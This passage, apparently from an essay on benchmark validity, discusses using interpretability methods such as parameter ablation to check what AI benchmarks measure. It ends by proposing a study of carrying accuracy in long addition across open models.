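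*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) tries to connect internal evidence to whole benchmarks. It disables parameters associated with an ability and reruns the benchmarks. If scores on a benchmark fall sharply, the model probably needs those parameters to do well on it. This can reveal benchmarks that depend on abilities other than those their names suggest. But an ability can be necessary without explaining why some models score higher than others. Similarly, every car needs a fuel pump to run, but fast cars don't necessarily have better fuel pumps than slow ones.

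For reasoning, researchers would also have to decide which mechanisms count as reasoning. A model might solve syllogisms with one mechanism and plan a journey with another, and a second model might use different mechanisms for both. This variation would make a reasoning benchmark much harder to validate by examining models' internals, because researchers could not find one mechanism and then look for it in every model. It would not prove the benchmark invalid, since an attribute need not work the same way in every respondent.

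Most of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and outside researchers cannot change the activations of leading models whose developers keep the parameters private. If Lindsey and colleagues' success rate held for a benchmark of 1,000 items, about 750 answers would remain unexplained, probably including many of the most complicated ones.

A narrower attribute, such as accuracy in carrying, is a more realistic target for now. Researchers could measure the noise in the carries of twenty open models, predict which sums each model will get wrong, and then reduce the noise in some of the models to see whether their scores rise. Success at both steps would be strong evidence that a test of long addition is a valid measure of carrying accuracy among those models.
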